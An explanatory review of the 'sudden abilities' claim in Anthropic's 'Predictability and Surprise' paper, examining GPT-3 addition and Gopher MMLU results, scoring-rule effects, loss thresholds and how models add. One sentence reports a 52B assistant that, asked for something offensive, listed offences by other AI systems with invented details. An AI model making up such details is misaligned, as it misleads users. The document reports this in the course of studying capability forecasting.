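# Sudden abilities in large language models: the three examples in "Predictability and Surprise"

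## What the paper claims about sudden abilities

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. In the process, it picks up abilities that nobody programmed into it, such as translation, arithmetic and writing code. Developers can forecast quite closely how much a model's predictions will improve when they build it bigger, but they have found it much harder to forecast which abilities it will gain. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is about this mismatch.

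The authors worked at Anthropic, an AI company. They posted the paper on 15 February 2022, and a revised version appeared that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They wrote for policymakers, engineers, funders and academics. Much of the paper is about why companies would keep building and releasing models without fully knowing what they could do, and what governments and researchers might do about it. The passage on sudden abilities takes up about a page.

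### Scale, loss and scaling laws

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. A 6B model has six billion. Scale means that size together with the data and computing power used in training. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point in a text it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is its average error at this task, so lower is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is about 3 if the probability was 5% and about 0.1 if it was 90%.

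A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to existing models, that gives the loss from the scale. It is usually a power law, for instance

L(N) = (N/c)^(−a),

where N is the number of parameters and the fit supplies the positive constants c and a. If a were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have 79% of the loss, and the next tenfold increase would shrink it by the same proportion again. Such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of sudden abilities by researchers mostly at Google.

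Ability is different from loss, and researchers measure it with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. They often use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples into the model's input before a new question, without any further training.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that large generative models combine high predictability with high unpredictability, a combination that they called "unusual" in February and "paradoxical" in June. They break it down into four features:

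- General performance improves smoothly with scale. The loss falls as scaling laws predict, and a lower loss tends to go with better scores on many tasks, though only loosely and on average.
- A specific ability can be near absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. The authors call this abrupt specific capability scaling, or, for short, a jump.
- Inputs are open-ended. People can ask a model about anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to type the input that draws it out.
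- Outputs are open-ended. When the authors asked a 52B assistant to tell them something offensive, it produced a list of offences by other AI systems, with some of the details made up.

Smooth scaling gives companies a reason to invest in larger models because they can predict how much the loss will fall for a given amount of spending. It is much less certain which abilities will come with that fall.

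### How a smooth average can hide a jump

Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons why a model's loss can follow a smooth curve while its abilities change suddenly. One is that any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely changes.

Suppose a task accounts for 1 in 100,000 tokens, and moving to a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1. The probability the model gives the right token rises from 5% to 90%, which for many purposes is the difference between useless and competent. But the average loss over all text falls by only 2.9 divided by 100,000, or about 0.00003. That change would be invisible on the paper's scaling-law charts, where the loss axis runs from about 2 to 7. The argument depends on the task being rare, because a similar improvement on one token in ten would lower the average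 by 0.29, which people would notice.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They assume that a model's knowledge comes in discrete skills, that it learns the most frequently used ones first, and that the kth most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with the n most common skills then has extra loss from the rarer skills it lacks. This extra loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n^a, which is a power law, even though the model learns each skill all at once. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets, but found only tentative evidence that skill frequencies follow the required pattern for real language models. More direct support comes from Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026). According to the review of earlier work in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized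 Units* (2026), they split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

The other reason is an analogy with weather. Daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages because single data points vary more than broad averages do. This reason is less apt, because a day's temperature varies around the seasonal mean and returns to it, whereas a model family that learns to add at one size usually keeps that ability at the next size up. The analogy explains why average performance can be steadier than performance on a single task, but not why performance on one task should stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. Both arguments show that jumps are compatible with scaling laws, but neither gives a reason to expect them. "Predictability and Surprise" concedes that it is "not clear when or why" jumps happen.

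"Predictability and Surprise" cites three published results as evidence that abilities can jump suddenly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 1% in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters to 80% in the model with 175 billion. In DeepMind's Gopher family, accuracy on a benchmark of exam questions rose from just above guessing to 60% in the largest model. When Google researchers doubled the size of a model that writes code, the share of sampled programs that solved a given programming problem rose from 6% to 13%.

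### From jumps to dangers without warning

On some tasks every small model scores near zero, or near chance, and a large one scores well. Harmful abilities might emerge in the same way, so a developer who has tested only smaller models may have no warning that a bigger one can do something dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues state this cautiously, calling their three examples "relatively anodyne" and writing only that harmful abilities may emerge at scale and may be hard to anticipate.

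The argument in "Predictability and Surprise" depends mostly on inferring from small models' flat scores that there is no warning before an ability appears. This assumes that a small model's score is the only thing about it worth measuring, but a model can get closer to the right answer long before it gets any answers right. The paper also generalizes to harmful abilities from three harmless tasks, which were chosen because they illustrate the pattern.

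"Unpredictable" also covers three claims that need different evidence. The first is that an ability rose abruptly, which testing enough model sizes with an agreed scoring rule can settle. The second is that nobody predicted the rise. To check this, one would look for forecasts from before the model existed, and Ganguli and colleagues cite none for their three examples. The third is that nobody *could* have predicted the rise. This is much stronger, since it requires that every method available at the time would have failed. A steep curve cannot establish it, because an abrupt change can still be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

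The introduction to "Predictability and Surprise" says that specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time", but the passage on jumps and the conclusion say only that they are difficult to anticipate. In a later survey, Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and conclude that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. That rules out one method of forecasting but leaves others open. In a blog post about the survey, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) wrote of abilities that "arise unexpectedly", which describes what people expected rather than what they could have known. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) explicitly separated sharpness from unpredictability, but then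 disputed both together.

Anthropic's September 2022 policy memo, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gives policymakers the strong version of the claim. It repeats that individual capabilities can't be predicted ahead of time, and explains that developers "can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge" as they scale up. This explanation is weaker than the claim, because it concerns what developers can do at present and "precisely" leaves room for a rough forecast. The memo uses the paper's milder word, "difficult", only for the consequences of building and releasing models. A legislator who read only the memo would come away with a firmer claim than the paper's section on jumps supports.

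### Abilities that nobody has tested

Developers could be unaware of what a model can do even if no ability appeared suddenly, because they cannot try every input. Ganguli and colleagues illustrate this with AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, so a product with one apparent purpose had the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

The researchers also ran their own experiment, in which a language model predicted whether defendants would commit another crime. They think language models should never be used for this purpose. The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, all with risk scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' likelihood of reoffending. For each person, the researchers gave the model a short description (sex, age, current charge, earlier convictions and juvenile record) and asked whether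 the person would commit another crime within two years. Each prompt began with fifty solved examples. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

The largest model, with 52B parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. It also reproduced COMPAS's racial skew. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. The 52B model's ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race, though the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did. "Predictability and Surprise" attaches heavy caveats to these results because the dataset contains biases and measurement errors.

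The experiment is good evidence that a model can have an ability its makers never intended or looked for, but weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues write that "such abrupt emergence" probably occurs in many other contexts, but their accuracy curve climbs gradually with model size, and they describe the rise in the racial ratio, which begins at around 12B, as smooth. Anyone who had put the question to the smaller models could have seen the ability coming, but nobody had a reason to ask. Better forecasting would not solve that problem, though wider testing might. "Predictability and Surprise" recommends more "red teaming", in which testers deliberately search for harmful behaviour before release.

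### How common jumps are

Ganguli and colleagues report that, in their experience, jumps occur in only a minority of tasks but "are not especially rare", though they describe this impression as anecdotal. They leave open how often jumps occur, on what kinds of task, why, and whether any early sign predicts them, and they call for a systematic study.

Within months, Wei and colleagues made a first count of sudden abilities. They used BIG-Bench, a collection of 210 tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions, and sorted the tasks by hand according to how scores changed with model size. They labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed.

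| Pattern across model sizes | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it (emergent) | 67 | 32% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
| Other (noisy, unrelated to size, worse with size) | 40 | 19% |

Sudden improvement on a third of tasks fits the description "a minority, but not especially rare". But of the 125 tasks where larger models clearly did better, just over half improved suddenly.

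The count probably overstates the role of size, though. Only 25 of the 67 tasks emerged within GPT-3 or LaMDA, a Google family. The other 42 emerged with PaLM, a later Google family whose smallest model has 8B parameters. Wei and colleagues put a task in this group if a PaLM model of any size was the first to beat chance. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62B PaLM beat chance while the 175B GPT-3 and the 137B LaMDA did not. Size cannot explain those results, and Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design. *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a longer tally by Wei, adds 51 tasks from MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Gopher jumped. Those 51 are hardly independent discoveries, since they all come from one benchmark.

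The scoring rule matters as well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases on BIG-Bench appear under two rules. One is exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. The other gives credit only when the model rates the correct multiple-choice option above all the others. Because neither rule gives partial credit, both can make steady progress look like a sudden rise. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those rules. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three of the tasks with rules that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

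More recently, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved predictably as the loss fell. Only 18 did, or 39%. The other 28 include "breakthrough" tasks, which resemble jumps, but also tasks where scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The experimental setup mattered too. Scores on a commonsense quiz were erratic in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the 39% figure and concludes that choosing metrics carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. Forecasts of particular scores therefore often fail, and jumps are only one of the reasons.

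Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jump. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, although addition is the usual example in this literature. To look for early signs, they took six tasks on which LaMDA had jumped and measured the loss on the correct answers instead of the score. In all six, the loss fell across the small models whose scores were still flat. Log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, was therefore rising before the jump, but Wei and colleagues could not use this to work out at what size the score would jump.

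Later work looked for the causes inside the models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of 14M to 410M parameters, training each size ten times from different random starting values. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The probability itself jumped, so an all-or-nothing score cannot explain the result, though these jumps occurred during training and not between models of different sizes. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers transplanted the new patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

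The point in training at which performance jumped varied from run to run. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs at 160M and 410M did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. With enough such runs, a developer could estimate how likely a model of a given size is to have the ability by the end of training, but not the step at which the model will learn it.

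## Three-digit addition in GPT-3

GPT-3 is a family of eight language models, from 125M to 175B parameters, that OpenAI trained on general text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced the models and tested, among other things, whether they could do arithmetic without being trained for it.

### OpenAI's test

To test three-digit addition, the researchers drew 2,000 random pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They gave the models each pair as a question, such as "Q: What is 556 plus 497?", and had them write the answer. In the few-shot version, fifty solved problems came before the question. The researchers scored answers by exact match, so any answer to this example other than 1053 earned no credit.

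Memorization probably does not explain the results. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 test problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found only 17. The search would have missed problems in other layouts, but the wrong answers also suggest that the model was calculating rather than recalling, because it often failed to carry a 1.

Ganguli and colleagues give a score of 8% at 13B parameters, in addition to the two figures quoted earlier, and describe an ability that appears suddenly "after several orders of magnitude of nothing". An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the score at every model size. The last column of the table below is calculated from the few-shot scores, and the next part explains the calculation.

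| Parameters | Score with one example | Score with fifty examples | Right answers out of 2,000 (fifty examples) | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15% | 0.15% | 3 | 11% |
| 350M | 0.00% | 0.45% | 9 | 17% |
| 760M | 0.10% | 0.30% | 6 | 14% |
| 1.3B | 0.30% | 0.55% | 11 | 18% |
| 2.7B | 0.45% | 0.75% | 15 | 20% |
| 6.7B | 0.95% | 0.90% | 18 | 21% |
| 13B | 15.4% | 8.4% | 168 | 44% |
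| 175B | 65.5% | 80.4% | 1,608 | 93% |

The percentages in "Predictability and Surprise" are right, but the description is too strong. The range from 125M to 6.7B parameters is a factor of 54, less than two orders of magnitude. "Nothing" is also not quite accurate, because a model that always answered 999, the most common sum, would get about 2 of the 2,000 problems right, and every model from 350M upwards did better. The number of right answers rose from 3 to 18, with one dip.

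OpenAI trained no model between 13B and 175B parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, so the data fit both a steady climb in accuracy through that range and a jump at one particular size. Accuracy was already rising steeply before that gap, with the few-shot score increasing ninefold between 6.7B and 13B as model size roughly doubled.

The scores also depended on the number of examples in the prompt. The 13B model did better with one example than with fifty, and the reason isn't clear from the scores. With no examples, it scored only 1.4%, and the 175B model scored 34.2%. On a chart of the no-example scores, almost the whole rise would therefore come after 13B, while the one-example chart has a large step before 13B.

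Two-digit addition, an easier version of the task, also gave an earlier sign. The few-shot score was 4.5% at 1.3B, 8.9% at 2.7B, 11.9% at 6.7B, 55.5% at 13B and 100% at 175B. A developer who had only the 13B model and looked at both tasks would have had good reason to expect a much larger model to add three-digit numbers, but little basis for predicting a score of 80%.

### Accuracy per digit

Longer answers are more likely to be marked wrong under exact-match scoring, because the model has more chances to make an error. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, and errors on different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. A score of 8.4% then implies that the model gets about 44% of digits right, since 0.44³ is about 0.084, and a score of 80.4% implies about 93%. The score rises almost tenfold while the accuracy per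 digit only about doubles.

This makes the rise much gentler, but the curve still bends. Implied accuracy per digit rose from 11% to 21% over a 54-fold increase in size, then from 21% to 44% when the size roughly doubled. Compounding errors cannot fully explain the second increase.

The results on longer sums do not fit the assumption that accuracy per digit is the same for sums of any length. If the 175B model got 93% of digits right, it would solve about 75% of four-digit additions and 70% of five-digit ones. It actually solved 25.5% and 9.3%, which imply 71% and 62% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit fell as the sums got longer, perhaps because there are more carries to track or because long sums are rarer in the training text.

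The calculation has two further problems. About half of the answers in the test have four digits, as 1053 does, so the cube root is only approximate. GPT-3 also does not necessarily write one digit at a time, because its tokens can hold several digits. If a model writes a whole answer as one token, errors cannot compound from digit to digit. The figures per digit are best read as an illustration of how much a scoring rule can change the shape of a curve, not as a measurement of anything inside GPT-3.

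### Changing the scoring rule

Schaeffer and colleagues made the general version of this argument and tested it on OpenAI's models. They start from the scaling law given earlier and turn its loss back into a probability. The probability of the right token is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^(−a)),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has k tokens and all must be right, the score under exact match is roughly p(N)^k. When p rises from 50% to 90%, the score on a one-token answer does the same, but the score on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 59%. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. A footnote concedes that this is untrue, and defends the approximation on the ground that its curves resemble the published ones.

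Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes that OpenAI then offered to the public: 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They did not repeat the three-digit test, and they had no access to the 13B model, where the steep rise appears in the 2020 data.

They first rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Under their formula, the expected distance is about k(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. Performance on answers of four or five digits improved smoothly when measured by edit distance, although it had jumped when measured by exact match.

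They then kept exact match and made the tests larger. A model with an accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems, even if it is slightly better than chance. With more problems, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks.

The result from larger tests is better supported than the claim that improvement is smooth. It agrees with the 2020 counts, in which small models got a handful of three-digit sums right, and it undermines the idea that small models lack the ability entirely. The evidence for smoothness comes from only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap before the largest, so a bend inside that gap would not show. Schaeffer and colleagues also call the improvement "predictable", but they rescored existing models. Forecasting the 175B model's score from the three smaller ones would have been a stronger test.

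Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence. One reply is that users often need an exact match. The answers 1054 and 9053 each differ from 1053 by one digit, but the second is off by 8,000, and neither is useful to someone adding up an invoice. For that person, the ability appears when the model starts getting whole answers right, even if its accuracy on individual digits was already improving smoothly. The same is true of a computer program that must run correctly. Edit distance might still help a developer predict the change in usefulness, but it does not make that change less sharp.

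Measures with partial credit can bend sharply too. The per-digit accuracies in the table do, if the rough assumption behind them holds. In the research described earlier, Wei and colleagues still found jumps after rescoring three BIG-Bench tasks with partial credit, and Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the right answer jump during training. Scoring probably explains much of the GPT-3 curve, but the case that it explains all of it is weak.

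### Whether smooth curves give warning

Even if a smooth measure underlies every jump, the question remains whether anyone could use it to forecast the jump. That question became pressing in 2022, when BIG-Bench's creators picked out seven tasks on which scores rose sharply at some model size. On the same tasks, the log-likelihood of the right answers rose smoothly.

On the optimistic reading, the two curves reflect one process. The model gives the right answer more and more probability, and the score rises sharply once this shift is large compared with the noise, or once each step is reliable enough for a whole chain of steps to succeed. Where this happens should depend on things a developer can examine in small models, such as the length of the answers, the scoring rule and how much the probabilities vary between questions. More cautiously, the optimists claim that a rising log-likelihood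 is evidence about whether an ability will appear, but not that it shows when. They also proposed a fair test, in which someone who has not seen the large models' scores tries to predict them from the small models.

A smooth rise in log-likelihood may not signal a coming jump in the score, because log-likelihood might rise just as smoothly on tasks where the score stays flat. Showing that the curves give a warning would require comparing tasks that jumped with tasks that did not. A smooth curve also has no marked point at which the score should turn upward. It does not prove that the underlying learning was gradual either, since a smooth average can hide an abrupt change inside the model.

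Wei and colleagues found that, in multiple-choice questions, the log-likelihoods of right and wrong options rose together for a long stretch before they separated. The larger models were giving less extreme probabilities in general, so a rise in the right answer's log-likelihood did not yet mean that the model could distinguish it from the wrong ones. The gap between the two log-likelihoods would have been a better measure of that ability.

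For addition the link ought to be tighter, because each problem has one right answer. If a model samples its answers at random from its own probabilities, its expected score under exact match is the average probability it gives to the right answer. But the average log-likelihood does not determine that average probability. A model that gives every right answer a probability of 0.95% has practically the same average log-likelihood as one that gives half of them 90% and the other half 0.01%, yet the first would score about 1% and the second about 45%. To predict the score, a developer would also need to know how the probabilities are spread across problems and how that spread changes with model size.

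The sceptics are right that a smooth curve alone is a poor forecast, but the curve tracks only one summary number, and small models provide other evidence. A developer of GPT-3 could also have looked at the probabilities on individual problems, at two-digit sums and at the effect of changing the prompt. The exchange ended with a proposed experiment more than a result, so it does little to show whether developers could have predicted the jump.

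### Smaller models that can add

Much smaller models can add now than in 2020. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave four newer models three-digit additions, with one solved example in the prompt. Meta's Llama 3 scored 100% at both 8B and 70B parameters, OLMo 2 scored 99% at 7B, and Gemma 2 scored 98.5% at 9B. None had extra training for arithmetic.

These problems were easier than OpenAI's. Both numbers and their sum had three digits, and no problem required a carry. Only about one in nine of OpenAI's 2,000 random problems, or some 220, would meet those conditions. Even so, a 7B model from a later family did far better than the 6.7B GPT-3 model. The later model solved 99% of these problems, while GPT-3, given one example, solved fewer than a tenth of the similarly easy problems in OpenAI's set. It got only 19 of the 2,000 right, so this holds even if all 19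 were easy ones.

The jump at between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters was therefore specific to the GPT-3 family, with its own training data, tokens and amount of training. We can't tell from the later scores which of these made the difference. A forecast based on parameter count alone would have greatly overestimated the size that later models needed for three-digit addition. A developer also could not assume that a small model lacked an ability because an older model of the same size did.

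### How models add

Baeumel and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out whether they handle units, tens and hundreds separately. This would be surprising in Llama 3, which reads and writes a number such as 578 as a single token. They first looked for neurons (the small components of a model's layers) whose activity depended on the digits in one position. They then ran one problem through the model while replacing those neurons' activity with their activity from another problem.

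For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. When the researchers ran the first problem with the "units" neurons set as they were in the second, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. But in the 8B Llama model, such swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The groups of neurons were also large, so the experiment supports a division of labour between them but doesn't show in detail how the model adds.

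This means the compounding argument may apply within the model, though not to its output tokens. Llama 3 writes the sum in one step, but the answer is right only if the groups for units, tens and hundreds all work correctly. If each group improved gradually, the share of correct answers could still rise steeply. This is an inference, because every model in the study could already add, so the study didn't show how the ability develops.

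Carries seem to work differently. When the swapped units came from a problem with a carry, the last digit usually changed without the tens digit going up by one. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carrying. Nobody can tell from GPT-3's scores whether it works similarly, but if it does, a failure of that mechanism could explain its missed carries.

Researchers have not settled how language models add. In their survey of rival findings, Baeumel and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a sum between 200 and 290. Other researchers found two routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Still others propose that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by a procedure like turning the hand of a clock. Some of these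 accounts may describe parts of the same mechanism. For instance, a neuron that responds to sums between 200 and 290 could belong to a group of neurons that handles the hundreds digit.

A model may use different methods for different sums. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) tested the 2B version of Gemma 2 on sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and the model did better when the longer number came first. Different parts of the model mattered most when the two numbers were equally long, when one had a single digit, and when neither was true. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one small model. But if GPT-3 also switched methods with length, there would be no reason to expect the same accuracy per digit on three-digit and five-digit sums.

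The "phase transitions" in that title are changes between one kind of problem and another in a trained model, not changes during training or between model sizes. Neither study tracked the mechanism for addition as it formed, so neither can show whether it forms suddenly.

Evidence from simpler settings suggests that the ability to add might arrive suddenly as a single model trains. Ganguli and colleagues point to "grokking", a sudden improvement during the training of a single model on an algorithmic task. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how accuracy on new problems rises sharply long after accuracy on the training problems has. Baherwani and colleagues tied the jump they found on repeated sequences to a change in attention patterns. But a sudden change in one component doesn't necessarily mean that a whole ability arrives at once, particularly if addition depends on separate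 parts for each digit and for carrying. Researchers could find out by looking for those parts in copies of a model saved before, during and after it learns to add.

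## Gopher's score on the MMLU exam questions

The next example in "Predictability and Surprise" is the performance of DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, including medicine, law, history and mathematics. Unlike three-digit addition, which is a single narrow skill, an MMLU score is an average over many skills. Every question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25%. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk averaged 34.5%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts would average about 90%.

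A jump on MMLU is in one way stranger than a jump in addition, because models would have to gain knowledge of dozens of subjects at about the same size. The jump might come from something the subjects have in common, such as the test's answer format.

### DeepMind's test

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes six models with 44M to 280B parameters, the largest called Gopher. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues trained each model on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code, so differences between the models come mostly from size and the computing power that goes with it.

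For each MMLU question, the researchers gave the model a line introducing the subject, five solved examples, and the new question with its options labelled (A) to (D). They counted the label to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The model had to connect the right answer with its letter, but never had to write the answer out.

The table shows the MMLU scores beside scores on two reading benchmarks, RACE and LAMBADA. RACE is a set of multiple-choice reading exams, and the scores here are for the high-school version. In LAMBADA, the model supplies the last word of a passage.

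| Parameters | MMLU | RACE | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417M | 25.7% | 27.2% | 51.9% |
| 1.4B | 27.3% | 26.0% | 62.1% |
| 7.1B | 29.5% | 30.6% | 68.5% |
| 280B | 60.0% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

"Predictability and Surprise" describes the small models as having under 6B parameters, though the largest of them has 7.1B. It correctly says that these models did only a little better than chance. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the 7.1B model's score of 29.5% still means roughly 600 more right answers than guessing would give, which is far too many to be luck.

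From 417M to 7.1B, the MMLU score rose by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in size. From 7.1B to 280B, it rose by about 19 points per tenfold increase. At the earlier rate, the largest model would have scored about 34%, so growth did accelerate. But DeepMind trained no model between 7.1B and 280B, a fortyfold gap, so these scores, like GPT-3's on addition, fit a sudden jump and a steady rise equally well.

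GPT-3's score can't show how a Gopher model of the same size would have done, because GPT-3 was trained on different data. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with 175B parameters, whereas a straight line between Gopher's last two scores would put a model of that size at about 56%.

The change in score also varied widely by subject. Between the 7.1B and 280B models, marketing rose from 27.4% to 83.3% and US history from 27.9% to 78.9%. Abstract algebra fell from 28.0% to 25.0%, and high-school mathematics rose only from 23.0% to 23.7%. Rae and colleagues concluded that larger models were "unlikely to spontaneously understand these topics".

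They were talking about scale alone, but flat scores poorly predicted how soon models would improve at mathematics. The best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Google's Minerva, which achieved the higher score, had extra training on mathematical text.

Even Gopher's loss did not follow a scaling law. Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size on several collections of text. The models from 417M to 7.1B lay close to a power law, but the 280B model clearly departed from it on most of the collections. They suggest that they trained it too little or that the power law breaks down at that scale. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted both a lower loss and a lower exam score than Gopher's.

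Leaked questions could have contributed to the rise, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, and MMLU was too new for Rae and colleagues to filter its questions out of that data. However, their policy was to filter out older benchmarks, which would include RACE, and RACE scores jumped in the same way.

### Size, data and loss

In March 2022, DeepMind published results for Chinchilla, a 70B-parameter model trained on about four times as much data as Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, so a model didn't need 280B parameters to gain whatever Gopher gained between 7.1B and 280B.

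Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed plotting scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and used twelve benchmarks to test copies saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300M to 6B parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

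On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose smoothly as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exams, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The 28 smaller models, including 6B models trained on up to 250 billion tokens, all stayed near chance on MMLU. The 6B model trained on 3 trillion tokens, however, crossed the threshold. The smaller Gopher models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens, might also have done much better with longer training.

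This suggests a way to calculate the size at which an ability appears. Suppose the amount of training data is fixed and the loss follows the scaling law given earlier, plus a floor F that no increase in size can get below:

L(N) = F + (c/N)^a.

If scores leave chance level when the loss falls below a threshold T, they do so at a size of

N* = c × (T − F)^(−1/a).

More training data lowers the floor, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. The formula also shows why N* is hard to estimate. If a were 0.3, halving the distance between T and F would make N* ten times as large, so a small error in T or F would cause a large error in the forecast.

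Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring rule had created the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued about jumps in general. They measured the probability of the correct option instead and found the same threshold. They then tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. This score improved while the loss was still above the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, and it can halve that to 0.75 by giving each option 25% instead. The models beat 0.75 only once their loss had reached the threshold.

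The threshold is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain sudden abilities. But scores start to climb gradually, rather than jump, once the loss falls below it. The figure of 2.2 cannot be applied to Gopher, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. In principle, a developer could find the threshold for a new family of models by training a small model for a long time, then use a scaling law to estimate when a larger one would cross it. This would work only for abilities that the small model eventually gained.

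### Knowledge and answer format

A low score on MMLU could mean that a model doesn't know the answers, or that it can't match the answers it knows to their letters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* by scoring each of three Chinchilla models twice, once on the letters and once on the probabilities it gave to the text of the answers.

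| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model appears to be guessing when scored by answer letter, but it scores 7 points above chance when scored by answer text. It therefore had some knowledge that the usual test missed.

The researchers also wrote questions that required no knowledge. Each gave a word fragment and asked which of four options was identical to it. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models had learned to reply with one of the four answer letters, but they gave each letter equal probability.

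Inside the 70B model, Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that read the letter of the correct option and copied it into the answer. The model used largely the same components to answer the questions that required no knowledge. However, this explanation only partly accounted for what the heads did when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

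Small models therefore lacked both knowledge and the ability to handle the format. The format can't account for the whole rise, because the score by answer text, which doesn't depend on choosing letters, also rose from 32% to 65% between 7B and 70B. That score is an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a model may favour an answer for its wording.

Difficulty answering by letter might also explain why Gopher's RACE scores rose sharply. RACE supplies the passage, so a model doesn't need to have memorized the facts, and the 7.1B model could already finish passages well enough to score 68.5% on LAMBADA. But Du and colleagues found that RACE scores rose smoothly from the start in their own models. They attribute the threshold on MMLU to its harder questions. They found the same threshold on word problems that required written answers, so letters cannot be the only cause of these thresholds.

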